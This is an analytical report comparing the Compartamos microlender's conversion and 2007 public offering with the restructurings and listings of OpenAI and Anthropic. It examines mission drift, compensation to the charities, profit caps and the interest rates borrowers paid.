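# Compartamos and the conversion of AI labs: what a microlender's public offering shows about mission drift

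## The lender, the AI labs and the terms of the comparison

Compartamos is a Mexican lender that makes small business loans, mostly to poor women. It began in 1990 as a charity, moved its lending into a for-profit company in 2000 and listed that company on the stock market in April 2007. The company's first shareholders, including the charity, had paid about $6 million for their shares. At the 2007 price the company was worth more than $1.5 billion, roughly 250 times as much. Its borrowers were paying around 100% a year in interest and value added tax. CGAP (2007), a consortium of aid donors that had given the charity $2 million in 1996, calculated an interest rate of 86.3% before tax by dividing the interest Compartamos earned in 2005 by the average amount it had out on loan.

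Before the listing, three bodies with a social purpose owned about 68% of the shares: Compartamos AC, the original charity; a fund run by ACCION, a US nonprofit that supports small lenders; and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private-sector investment. Directors, managers and other private Mexican investors held the rest. The episode is puzzling because owners committed to helping the poor had a clear majority, yet the poor still paid rates high enough to make Compartamos one of the most profitable banks in Mexico.

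Two AI companies now raise a similar problem. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a public purpose written into its legal form and listed in November 2026. How far the Compartamos case applies to either company depends on legal form, timing and what one counts as a departure from a mission.

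### Lending to groups

Microlending means lending small sums, typically a few hundred dollars, to people whom ordinary banks turn away because they have no property to pledge. Microlenders had borrowers' neighbours guarantee the loans instead. According to Latin America Bureau's *Compartamos*, Compartamos clients met weekly in groups of twelve or more and promised to cover the shortfall whenever a member could not pay, so each woman had a reason to care whether the others could repay. *Microfinance Meets the Market* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2008) gives equal weight to a simpler method, threatening never to lend to a defaulter again, which works with or without a group. The best microlenders recover 98% or more of what they lend.

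Small loans are expensive to make even when borrowers repay them. A loan officer has to assess, process and monitor a $400 loan in much the same way as a $4,000 one, so the cost per dollar lent rises as loans get smaller. Among the 346 lenders that Cull and colleagues examined, the median bank spent 12 cents a year on running costs for every dollar outstanding, and the median charity-type lender spent 26 cents. The charities spent more per dollar because their loans were much smaller; they spent about half as much per borrower as the banks did. The Star Tribune put Compartamos's cost of serving a client at around $152 a year on an average loan of $450, or 34 cents on the dollar. A lender with costs that high must charge a rate that would look outrageous on a mortgage just to break even, though Compartamos charged well above its costs.

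### Charities, companies and listings

A charity may make a profit, and most of the lenders in Cull and colleagues' data that covered their costs were nonprofits. But a charity must put any surplus back into its mission and may not distribute it to owners or insiders. This can make it harder to compete with ordinary companies for staff. Weisz (2026), in *OpenAI vs Complexly*, points out that OpenAI as a nonprofit could not pay researchers in shares, as Google and Meta could, because that would have turned charitable assets to private gain.

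There is a way round this, and Compartamos and OpenAI both took it. A charity can own part of a company that does distribute profits. The charity's own portion remains locked to its purpose, but the other shareholders may do what they like with theirs. Compartamos AC held 39.2% of the lending company before the listing, which means that the old restriction still covered about two-fifths of the profit. (ACCION, another nonprofit, was under a similar restriction with its 18.1%.)

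A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose shareholders may take profits and sell their shares, but whose directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with a public benefit stated in the company's charter. This duty applies to how directors make decisions and, unlike charity law, does not prevent the company from distributing its surplus to shareholders.

A listed company's shares trade on a public exchange, where almost anyone can buy them. The first sale of shares to the public is the initial public offering. In a primary sale the company issues new shares and receives the money, while in a secondary sale existing holders sell their own shares and keep the proceeds. The Compartamos offering was secondary, so the holders who sold about 30% of the company received the roughly $450 million and the bank received nothing. As CGAP observed, once a market for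 the shares exists, owners no longer need dividends to profit. They can sell their shares at a price that includes what buyers expect the company to earn from its customers in the future.

### Three histories side by side

| | Compartamos | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 1990, as a charity | 2015, as a nonprofit | 2021, as a public benefit corporation |
| Private investors enter | 2000, through a new for-profit lender | 2019, through a capped-profit company under the nonprofit | From the start |
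| Later steps | 2002, first bonds; 2006, banking licence | October 2025, recapitalisation | 2023, Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Listing | April 2007 | Confidential papers in June 2026; not yet listed | November 2026 |

The year 2000 is a slight simplification. *Social Entrepreneurship Banco Compartamos* (Baron, 2008), a Stanford teaching case, puts the change in 2001, and some shareholders had paid in capital as early as 1998 to support the licence application. The charity converted because it had about 60,000 borrowers and wanted many more, and commercial banks were unlikely to lend much to a charity. As a company, it reached 616,000 borrowers by the end of 2006.

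OpenAI's reasons were similar, except that it had to pay for researchers and computing rather than loans. Its 2019 arrangement limited what investors could earn, which Compartamos did not do. Weisz puts the limit at 100 times the sum invested, with anything beyond it going to the nonprofit. The same cap on Compartamos shares would have limited their owners' gains to about $600 million, well below the company's $1.5 billion valuation in 2007. OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 removed the cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds shares in the corporation and appoints its board.

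OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June 2026. A confidential filing lets regulators review a company's finances before investors see them, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*. Anthropic had disclosed its own plans a week earlier, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). OpenAI has since moved more slowly. In August its finance chief told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. By 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gave the date as the first half of 2027.

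Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its safeguard against mission drift is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. Anthropic has been public for only weeks, so there is almost no record of how the trustees act when public shareholders disagree with them.

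No published work appears to have compared Compartamos with the AI labs. Weisz's essay is the closest in method, but its other case is Complexly, an educational video company that moved in the opposite direction when its owners gave up their stake so that it could become a nonprofit. Each parallel in this report therefore has to rest on the facts about both Compartamos and the labs, without support from earlier scholarship.

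### What would count as mission drift

Critics have accused Compartamos of "mission drift" ever since the listing, but they have not all meant the same thing. Lewis (2007), who ran a fund that lends to microlenders, used the phrase in *What Would Leland Stanford Do?* for a weakening focus on the very poor. CGAP's *Are We Drifting Yet?*, an article written from inside Compartamos three and a half years after the listing, described a fear that investors would override clients' interests by pressing for higher rates and quick profits. In this report, the term means a lasting change in what an organisation does, away from its stated social purpose and towards other goals such as profit.

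To test for drift in that sense, one must first establish what changed, using a measure that an outsider can check. The next step is to establish when the change happened relative to the arrival of private investors and to the listing, which may be years apart. The last and hardest step is to determine whether the organisation would have done the same without those investors. Evidence might come from similar organisations that never had private investors, or from particular decisions in which the investors' interest conflicted with the mission.

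The choice of starting date can determine the result of a comparison. The Compartamos insider reported that since the listing, the number of clients had grown from 614,000 to 1.75 million, 98% of them were still women, the average loan had barely changed in pesos, and the average interest rate had fallen to 68% before tax. Global Partnerships, itself an investor in microfinance, nonetheless cites the listing as a case of deepening drift, with windfalls for investors while the number of borrowers grew. The insider's figures are evidence against the claim that going public drove rates up. But they begin in 2007, seven years after private investors came in, so they cannot show what difference those investors had already made.

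Average loan size can also be a misleading measure of mission drift. The average outstanding loan at Compartamos rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006, and some observers concluded that the company was abandoning its poorest clients. CGAP was doubtful. Compartamos had raised its ceiling on first loans, and almost every new client chose the largest loan on offer, which suggests that the old ceiling had kept clients from borrowing as much as they wanted. Evidence that branches were moving to richer neighbourhoods would have persuaded CGAP more, though it noted that public data rarely settle such arguments. It may be more useful to study where the money goes. *The Relationship Between Microfinance Mission Drift and Financial Returns to Stakeholders* (Serrano-Cinca, Fuertes-Callén and Cuéllar-Fernández, 2022) examines what staff, governments, savers and creditors receive when a lender drifts,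 using data on 534 microlenders.

Whether an organization has drifted depends on which mission it is judged against. The insider described Compartamos's social goal as giving as many people as possible access to financial services in the least time. High interest rates that pay for fast growth are consistent with that goal, but they might count as drift if the goal were to make borrowers less poor. The problem is harder with OpenAI, which by Weisz's count has changed its mission statement six times in nine years. In the first version, OpenAI promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which is hard to reconcile with taking money from investors who expect one. It seems fairest to judge conduct against the wording in force at the time, and to treat each rewording as possible drift in itself.

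Even with the wording fixed, an AI lab's success at its mission is harder to measure than the lender's. A lower interest rate plainly helps borrowers, the people the lender's mission is about. There is no measure that simple for benefiting humanity, and the people a badly built AI system might harm are often not its customers.

### Two cautions

Compartamos charged high rates before it had private investors. In 1995, when Mexico went through a devaluation and a burst of inflation, the charity raised its effective annual rate above 100% so that repayments would still cover its costs in real terms. After inflation subsided, the founders and managers discussed lowering the rate and could have done so, but they kept it high to pay for expansion, aiming to reach a million poor women as soon as possible. By the test above, private investors therefore did not cause the high price. Ownership of the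 surplus changed in 2000. CGAP thought the pricing defensible while Compartamos was a charity, because all profit had to be used to serve poor Mexicans. From 2000 part of the same margin belonged to private shareholders, and in CGAP's view the conflict between borrowers and owners began then, with the listing only making it visible. Whether the investors kept the rate from falling sooner is harder to determine. The prospect of investors may also have shaped decisions before any of them had bought a share, since everyone involved, including donors, had expected from early on that the charity would probably have to hand its lending to a for-profit company.

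The other caution is that Anthropic was never a charity. It had no charitable business to transfer and no surplus once legally reserved for the public, so "conversion" in the strict sense applies only to OpenAI. Anthropic more closely resembles the Compartamos company after 2000, a business that had a declared social purpose and private shareholders from its first day. Anthropic can still drift from its purpose, and the same test applies, but it has no charitable period to use as a baseline.

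## What each charity received for its business

A charity that hands a growing business to a company with private shareholders gives up part of the business's future earnings. Fair compensation is hard to judge at the time, because most of the value lies in profits not yet made. Compartamos AC took cash for its loans and bought shares in the new lender alongside the other founding investors. OpenAI's nonprofit kept a claim on all profits above a limit, and in October 2025 it exchanged that claim for a larger holding of ordinary shares.

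### How the loans changed hands

Compartamos AC built its business on fairly little outside money. CGAP (2007) counted $6.3 million in grants and near-grants. USAID, the US government's aid agency, gave the first $50,000 in 1990. The Inter-American Development Bank gave $150,000 in 1993 and lent $500,000 on such soft terms that CGAP counted the loan as a near-grant. The Mexican banker Alfredo Harp and his family gave $1.3 million in 1995, other Mexican donors gave $300,000 between 1995 and 1998, and CGAP itself gave $2 million in 1996. USAID gave the last $2 million to ACCION in 2000. ACCION spent $200,000 of it on technical help for the charity, gave the charity $800,000 to buy shares in the new lending company, and lent the company the remaining $1 million.

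Borrowers had paid for much of the rest, through profits that the charity kept and lent out again. CGAP estimated that without those profits, donors would have had to provide another $7 million to finance the assets the charity had by 2000.

According to InSight's *Oferta Pública Inicial de Banco Compartamos* (2007), ACCION's own account of the listing, the charity began setting up a company in 1997, once it could cover all its costs. In 2000 it moved its loans, staff and lending operations into Financiera Compartamos, a regulated lender that could not yet take deposits. The company started with about $6 million in capital. Its shares were bought by the charity, ACCION's Gateway Fund, the International Finance Corporation, an investment fund called ProFund, and private Mexican investors. Most of the private money came from individuals, including the charity's founders and managers.

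The company bought the charity's loans for well above their face value. The charity bought shares in the company, mainly with grants from CGAP and, through ACCION, from USAID.

The premium on the loans matters most for judging whether the charity got a fair price. Face value would have paid it only for the money that borrowers already owed. The premium had to cover everything else it had built: trained loan officers, a lending method that worked, and some 60,000 customers who repaid and usually borrowed again. CGAP describes the premium as recognizing that grants had funded the business through its earliest and riskiest years, but gives no figure for it.

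The charity does not seem to have received any shares for the business it had built. ACCION's fund paid $1 million for its stake, which was 18.1% of the company at the time of the listing. At the same price per share, the charity's 39.2% would have cost a little over $2 million, and the grants that CGAP names would have covered that. The charity appears to have paid for its shares on much the same terms as everyone else. If so, the premium was all it received for giving up three-fifths of the business.

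Managers of the charity were about to become shareholders in the company that was buying its loans, and as shareholders they stood to gain from a low price. That does not show that the price was too low. The International Finance Corporation and ACCION also invested in the company, and they had no obvious reason to want the charity to do badly. But the managers' conflict of interest is a good reason to want an independent valuation.

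### A gain of 250 times

The table shows each shareholder's stake just before the listing. CGAP reports the percentages and the sale proceeds. The amounts paid in are estimates that divide the original $6 million in proportion to each stake, assuming everyone paid the same price per share.

| Holder | Stake before listing | Paid in (estimate) | Worth at $1.5 billion | Received from the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
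| Compartamos AC | 39.2% | $2.4 million | $590 million | Over $100 million |
| ACCION's Gateway Fund | 18.1% | $1.1 million | $270 million | About $135 million |
| International Finance Corporation | 10.6% | $0.6 million | $160 million | About $40 million |
| Directors and managers | 23.7% | $1.4 million | $355 million | Over $150 million, with the row below |
| Other private Mexican investors | 8.5% | $0.5 million | $130 million | See above |

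The estimates are rougher for the private holders because ProFund had sold all its shares before the listing, and whoever bought them may have paid more than the original price.

The 250-fold gain had two parts. Between the company's start and the end of 2006, the book value of the shares, meaning the company's assets minus its debts, rose 21-fold, from $6 million to $126 million. Shareholders put in hardly any new money. The company earned more than 53% a year on their capital and kept over 80% of the profit to lend out again. In April 2007, buyers paid about 12 times book value, and multiplying 21 by 12 gives roughly 250.

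CGAP put the annual return at about 100%, compounded over eight years. At 100% a year, money doubles every year, so $6 million would grow to $1,536 million in eight years.

The second part of the gain surprised even insiders. In December 2006, four months before the offering, ACCION, one of the best-informed shareholders, thought buyers might pay three times book value. That would have made the company worth about $380 million, some 63 times what the shareholders had put in. Most of the eventual gain came from a higher price that ACCION did not foresee even then, let alone in 1998.

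Compartamos AC sold shares equal to 7.4% of the company, less than a fifth of its holding, and kept 31.8%. ACCION sold half of its stake, and its original $1 million became $135 million in cash after fees, plus a remaining holding worth about the same. Relative to what it paid for its shares, Compartamos AC did as well as any private investor, but that comparison leaves out the business it had also supplied.

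### Whether aid money made private fortunes

After the listing, CGAP traced the early grants to see whether they had been "used inappropriately to enrich private investors", and concluded that they had not. Nearly all the grants went to nonprofits and stayed there. None went to the lending company. ACCION used grant money to lend the company $1 million, which the company repaid early. Where the charity and ACCION used grant money to buy shares, they kept the shares, and the gains went back into their own work, which for Compartamos AC meant health and nutrition programmes for poor Mexicans. About five-eighths of the sale proceeds went to the three social shareholders. The private holders had not used public money to buy their stakes.

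CGAP also thought that donors had got good value. By the end of 2006 the grants came to about $10 for each current borrower and had helped attract more than $130 million from purely commercial sources. CGAP did not object in principle to private people profiting from something that aid had started, since donors pay for roads and dams knowing that some local businesses will profit from them.

CGAP was one of the donors, so it was partly judging its own decision. But it made nothing from the listing, because it had given grants rather than bought shares (Salmon, 2007, *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance*).

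CGAP's answer to the narrow question of where the cash went is convincing. It acknowledged that private shareholders, like the others, benefited somewhat from favorable loan terms. Development agencies and social investors lent the company more than $45 million, generally at commercial rates or higher, but sometimes for longer periods or against less security than a bank would have accepted. CGAP called these concessions modest, and they were modest compared with a gain of $1.5 billion.

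Tracing the cash does not settle whether value moved from the charity to private shareholders, however. Grants had paid for the years in which the lending method might have failed. Private investors arrived when it was working and the charity was covering its costs. If the premium on the loans was too small, part of what donors had paid for passed to the private shareholders, even though no grant money entered their accounts. CGAP recognised that the fairness of the premium was open to argument. It responded that the parties had to agree on the premium in 1998 without hindsight, when the company still looked like a high risk to private investors. It added that many of these investors, perhaps all, had social as well as financial motives. The Harp family fits that description, having given the charity $1.3 million and later bought about a tenth of the company's shares.

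That is a reasonable defence of the people who agreed the price, but a weaker one of the method. With a fixed payment, if the business turned out to be worth far more than anyone expected, the charity would gain only through the shares it could afford to buy. Each additional tenth of the company would have been worth $150 million to the charity at the listing.

In "What Would Leland Stanford Do?", Lewis quoted CGAP's figures on the division of the proceeds without disputing them, but said they made a compelling story that obscured the real problem. Interest on a small loan had once needed only to cover the lender's costs and perhaps pay for its growth. Now it also had to produce a profit for investors, so very poor people were paying extremely high rates partly to reward others for helping them. On this view, it hardly matters whether grant money reached private shareholders, because the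 money that made them rich came from borrowers.

Lewis also saw a mismatch between investors, who plan from the outset to leave with a profit, and donors, who have no particular reason to leave a programme that is working. He worried that extraordinary profits at a few successful lenders would discourage donors from supporting the thousands of smaller lenders that still depended on donations. An audit of Compartamos's grants would never detect that kind of harm.

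CGAP and Lewis can both be right, because they answered different questions. The grants stayed with nonprofits, but borrowers still paid for the private gains. A higher price for the charity would have given it more of the surplus without lowering borrowers' interest rates.

### OpenAI's profit cap

When buyer and seller cannot tell what a business will be worth, the seller can keep a claim on its future returns instead of taking a fixed price. OpenAI's nonprofit did this in 2019 by capping investors' profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit was entitled to everything beyond that. OpenAI said it expected to set lower multiples for later investors because they would be taking less risk.

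The cap was supposed to matter only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale no company had reached before. OpenAI said it aimed to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people, and it presented the cap as a way to ensure that any outsized profits from such a system would benefit humanity. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers who had campaigned against the company's original plan, puts the nonprofit's ordinary share of the company at about 2%, based on press reports from 2023. Almost all of the charity's financial interest therefore lay above the cap.

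Applying the same rule to Compartamos gives some idea of what a cap could have been worth to the charity. The private shareholders (directors, managers and other Mexican investors) held 32.2% of the company, so at the common price they had paid in just under $2 million. A 100-fold cap would have limited their total return to about $200 million. According to CGAP, they sold shares for about $150 million and kept others worth about $300 million at the offering price, for a total of about $450 million. The excess of about $250 million would have gone to Compartamos AC. That is more than twice what the charity received from selling its own shares, and it would have raised the charity's part of the company's total value from 39% to about 56%.

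This calculation counts unsold shares as if their owners had sold them at the offering price, and it leaves out the dividends they had already received. It exempts ACCION and the International Finance Corporation from the cap because their gains were going to development work anyway. It also assumes that under the cap, investors would have put in the same money and the company would have grown just as fast.

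The assumption that the investors would still have invested is plausible. If ACCION, only months before the listing, was expecting a price that implied a gain of 63 times, a limit of 100 times would not have taken away any gain the investors were counting on in 1998. It is more doubtful that the company would have grown as much. Once it was worth more than $600 million, the managers would have gained nothing more from their own shares, and they might have lost interest in expanding the company or in listing it at all.

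The result also depends heavily on the share price. By 1 June 2007 the shares had risen 66% above the offering price. At that price the private holders' remaining shares were worth about $500 million, and the excess going to the charity would have been about $450 million instead of $250 million. At the three times book value that ACCION had expected, the charity would have received nothing from the cap. A limit as high as 100 times has little effect unless the business is extremely successful, so investors give up little by accepting it early on but a lot by leaving it in place once the business takes off.

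### Money with conditions

According to CGAP's *Has the Microfinance Market Come of Age?*, a small group of founding shareholders put the original $6 million into Compartamos, and the company sold no further shares before the listing, even though other investors were interested. Profits from lending paid for much of the company's growth, so nobody was in a position to make the founding shareholders renegotiate their terms.

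OpenAI could not finance itself that way. Training larger models cost far more than its customers were paying, so the company kept going back to investors, who could ask for changes each time. OpenAI loosened the cap first. Press reports in 2023 said it had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it roughly every four years. If the imaginary cap on Compartamos had grown at that rate from the start, it would have reached 430 times the original investment by 2007, and a 250-fold gain would have been below it.

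Investors then made their funding conditional on OpenAI's restructuring. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if the company had not converted within two years. In the spring of 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

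OpenAI said that investors supplying capital on this scale wanted conventional shares. A buyer at a valuation of $157 billion cannot realistically hope for 100 times its money, so the cap on its own return may have mattered less than the uncertainty about what everyone else would receive. When the cap varies between funding rounds and a charity is entitled to whatever is left over, any one holding is hard to value and even harder to sell on a stock exchange.

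The conditions gave OpenAI's directors a strong reason to complete the exchange quickly, since by the autumn of 2025 about $20 billion of SoftBank's funding round depended on finishing by December. Such a deadline weakens a charity's position in negotiating the sale of its most valuable right, particularly when nearly the same people direct both the charity and the company that needs the money. At Compartamos, the overlap was instead between the charity's managers and the buyers of its business.

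### From a capped claim to 26%

OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with much less than it eventually received. Press reports in January 2025 valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. That was about 19% of the company at its October 2024 valuation, or about 9% at the higher valuation OpenAI was then seeking. In May 2025 OpenAI confirmed that it would remove the profit caps.

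The final terms took effect on 28 October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Capped claims became ordinary shares in OpenAI Group PBC, whose holders all benefit in proportion from any rise in its value. The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. That implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. At the percentages reported in January, its stake would have been worth between $45 billion and $95 billion at the same valuation, so the larger share gained it at least $35 billion. (The Foundation's powers over the company's board are separate from these shares and do not depend on how many it owns.)

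The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the value of each share rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From a starting value of $500 billion, the company would have to reach about $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares. OpenAI described the additional holding as significant but did not say how many shares it would involve.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much OpenAI will eventually earn. In a simplified calculation, V is everything the company ever pays out to its owners, and C is the most that all the capped holders together could have received before the nonprofit's claim began. If the nonprofit was entitled to 2% of everything up to C and all of anything above it, its old claim was worth 0.02C + (V − C) whenever V was larger than C. Its new shares are worth 0.26V, ignoring the warrant and any later dilution. The new shares are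 therefore worth more than the old claim only if V is less than about 1.32 times C.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that C was $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion in all, the nonprofit would get $10 billion under the old arrangement and $130 billion under the new one. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get about $4 trillion under the old arrangement and $1.3 trillion from its new shares. The warrant might add something in the second case, but it would have to be worth more than half of the company to close the gap.

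So OpenAI's nonprofit gave up most of its reward in the extreme case and received a much larger one in all the others. That would be prudent for an ordinary charity. ACCION sold half of its Compartamos shares for a similar reason, because too much of its money was tied up in one investment. But OpenAI's nonprofit had kept the excess specifically for the extreme case, since it thought AI might concentrate enormous wealth in the hands of a few shareholders. The new terms offer less protection against that outcome.

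Outsiders cannot compare the expected value of what OpenAI's nonprofit surrendered with that of the new stake and warrant it received, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its profit caps. Not For Private Gain complained about this secrecy. Annual increases in the caps were also due to have begun by the time of the exchange. Based on the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors, the statement calls it unlikely that the stake and warrant match the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up. That judgement comes from opponents of the restructuring, but OpenAI could answer it by publishing the terms.

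The same statement raises a problem with the warrant's incentives. The warrant pays only if the shares rise tenfold within a fixed period, so it gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer speed, including when it decides whether a model is safe to release. The old cap had no deadline, but it did reward the nonprofit for very large profits, so the conflict between money and caution existed before the warrant.

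A tax filing made public in December 2026 gives more recent figures. On 31 December 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, or about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The $26.8 billion appears to be the first valuation of the warrant. If so, the warrant is worth about a fifth as much as the shares, though that valuation depends heavily on assumptions about OpenAI's chances of growing tenfold.

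The total makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). It has probably grown since. In July 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) still gave the Foundation's stake as 26% and mentioned a possible valuation of $1 trillion at the listing, which would make the stake worth $260 billion. Selling new shares to other investors would reduce the percentage unless the Foundation also bought some.

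The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little of this wealth so far. It gave about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets. 金融界 reports that it has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that. At the recapitalisation, OpenAI promised $25 billion for health research and for technical work on making society resilient to AI, but gave no date. Compartamos AC, by contrast, had more than $100 million in cash as soon as its listing closed. The OpenAI Foundation will find it much easier to sell shares once they trade publicly, so the charity also has an interest in OpenAI's listing.

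Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to a coalition of nonprofits that has campaigned against the restructuring, say no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. They argue that a court or regulator could still order OpenAI to give the Foundation more shares. If that happened, the other shareholders would bear the cost, including anyone who bought at the listing believing the charity's claim was settled.

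## How interest charges became shareholder gains

The gains of Compartamos's founding shareholders began as interest on small loans. In 2005 the company took in 88.3 cents for every dollar it had out on loan. This is slightly more than the portfolio yield of 86.3% because it includes some interest on the company's own investments. CGAP broke this income down by where it went.

| Use of the income | Cents per dollar lent | Share of income |
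|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 36.4 | 41% |
| Cost of funding | 13.6 | 15% |
| Provisions for loan losses | 3.4 | 4% |
| Taxes | 11.3 | 13% |
| Profit | 23.6 | 27% |

Operating costs took the largest part, as expected with such small loans. Together with funding costs and loan losses, they came to 53.4 cents. A lender with the same costs and no profit would still have charged far more than the median microlender worldwide, whose yield that year was about 31%.

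The taxes in the table exclude value added tax, which borrowers paid at about 15% on top of their interest and Compartamos left out of its reported income. Fifteen per cent of 86.3 is about 13, which brings the cost to borrowers to roughly 99% a year. CGAP added a full 15 points and put the cost above 100%. According to CGAP, the loans became subject to this tax because the lending had moved into a for-profit company. The conversion therefore added a charge for borrowers that went to the government and did not benefit the lender or its shareholders.

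### What a normal profit would have saved borrowers

Management had more freedom over profit than over any other item in the table. Compartamos earned a 52.2% return on equity in 2005, while the norm for Mexican banks was 15%. CGAP calculated that a 15% return would have lowered the interest yield on its loans from 86% to 68%, a cut of only about a fifth.

If a profit of 23.6 cents per dollar lent was a 52.2% return on shareholders' capital, that capital must have been about 45 cents per dollar lent. A 15% return on it would have been 6.8 cents. Profit would then have been 16.8 cents lower, and the yield would have fallen to a little over 69%, which is close to CGAP's figure.

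However, this assumes that the tax bill would have stayed the same. Taxes of 11.3 cents were about a third of profit before tax, which suggests that they were mainly taxes on profit and would have shrunk with it. If so, the yield could have fallen to about 61%. A woman who owed $440 throughout the year would have saved about $80 before value added tax at CGAP's figure, or about $110 at 61%.

Either rate would still have looked outrageous to most people. CGAP made the calculation partly because people easily assume that a lender charging nearly 100% keeps most of it. For the shareholders, though, a return of 15% instead of 52.2% would have meant 71% less profit, and investors buy shares for the profit they expect. CGAP reckoned that if profits had been two-thirds lower, the shares would have sold for about two-thirds less, other things being equal. Cutting what borrowers paid by between a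 fifth and three-tenths would therefore have eliminated most of the owners' gain.

### What other lenders charged

Compartamos made unusually small loans for a country as rich as Mexico. CGAP measured loan size against national income per head, a rough guide to what a loan officer costs. Processing a $100 loan costs much more in Mexico than in Bangladesh because wages are higher.

| Lenders, 2005 | Average loan as share of national income per head | Portfolio yield |
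|---|---|---|
| Compartamos | 5.4% | 86.3% |
| Microlenders focused on the poor (median) | 16.3% | 35.4% |
| Village banks (median) | 23.1% | 47.2% |
| All microlenders (median) | 43.5% | 30.9% |

Village banks lend to groups, much as Compartamos did. Compartamos's loans were less than a quarter of the relative size of the village banks' loans, so some of the difference in what they charged was unavoidable. Loan size cannot explain all of the difference, because the lenders focused on the poor made smaller loans than the village banks and still charged less.

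Compartamos does not seem to have been inefficient. It spent the equivalent of 1.8% of national income per head on each borrower in a year, against a median of about 12% for all microlenders, and it had 197 borrowers per employee where the median lender had 127. Ashta and Hudon (2009), in *To whom should we be fair?*, judged its efficiency less favorably because its operating costs, at 36.4% of loans, were high even for lenders using the same method. But measuring costs as a percentage of loans makes any lender with very small loans look wasteful, so CGAP's cost per borrower is the fairer measure here.

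Compartamos was expensive, but not exceptionally so for Mexico. FINCA and ProMujer, which belong to nonprofit networks, had yields of 89% and 67% in 2005. In 2006, Finsol, a commercial rival that lent to groups in the same rural areas, had a yield of 81%, and Pronegocio, which belonged to the bank Banorte, had a yield of 46%. Two consumer lenders had yields of 74% and 79%, mostly from lending to people with salaries, who are cheaper to assess. Informal lenders charged between 4% and 48% a month.

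Later comparisons had similar results. The Center for Global Development's *Compartamos in Context* (2011) found that Compartamos's price was about average among Mexican microlenders in 2009, though the comparison required assuming that their loan terms differed only in the interest rate. *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit* (Karlan and Zinman, 2013) also placed Compartamos's price near the middle of the market and found no clear relationship between a lender's price and whether it was a nonprofit.

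This counts against the idea that private ownership alone produced the high rate. If lenders without private shareholders charged about as much, Compartamos might have too had it remained a charity. But lenders with similar prices can have very different margins, and a nonprofit keeps its margin for its mission. Smaller lenders may also have found it easy to charge 80% or 90% when the largest lender did.

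### What borrowers were told

CGAP calculated the yield from the money the lender had received and the loans outstanding. Borrowers instead saw a quoted rate, which could be far lower than the true one. Chuck Waterfield, who sold software to microlenders and founded MicroFinance Transparency to publish their prices, became the best-known critic of this practice. *Why We Need Transparent Pricing in Microfinance* (Waterfield, 2008) uses a hypothetical loan of $1,000 over 16 weeks, advertised at 3% a month, which sounds like 36% a year. A 2% fee and interest charged on the original sum throughout the loan raised the annual rate to 78%, and compulsory savings raised it to 105%.

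He later did the same for a real Compartamos loan of 3,000 pesos, about $300, which the microfinance news service MicroCapital describes. Compartamos quoted 4% a month, which sounds like 48% a year. The borrower made 16 weekly payments of 221.68 pesos, or 3,547 pesos in all.

The interest was "flat", meaning that the lender charged 4% of the full 3,000 pesos each month, even after the borrower had repaid most of it. Over the life of the loan she owed, on average, a little more than half of the original sum, and the interest came to 86% a year of that average balance. The lender also counted four weeks as a month, which fits 13 "months" into a year and raises the rate to 93.7%. Value added tax brought it to 107%.

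Compartamos also required her to put 10% of the loan into savings at the start, so she paid interest on 3,000 pesos but could spend only 2,700. Mulligan (2010), writing for Waterfield's organisation in *New Paper*, puts the cost with savings included at 129%. If she renewed the loan all year, she would pay roughly 1,800 pesos in interest and tax and have, on average, less than 1,400 pesos to use.

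These terms date from around 2010, after the listing, so the rates do not apply exactly to 2005, but the method of quoting matters more here than the exact figures. The most doubtful part of the calculation is whether to count the required savings as a cost. The Center for Global Development's *Does Compartamos Charge 195% Interest?* (2011) at first did so, but reversed this after Carlos Danel, a Compartamos founder, replied that borrowers kept the savings at other banks, where Compartamos could not enforce the rule. MicroCapital reports that Compartamos took the savings of borrowers who failed to pay, while Karlan and Zinman say that it did not claim them as collateral. It seems safest to treat 107% as the price of this loan and 129% as an upper estimate.

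(The 195% in that title also includes compounding, which assumes that the borrower could have reinvested every peso of interest at the same rate. The Center for Global Development itself thought 79%, before tax, savings and compounding, the better figure for judging whether Compartamos was profiteering.)

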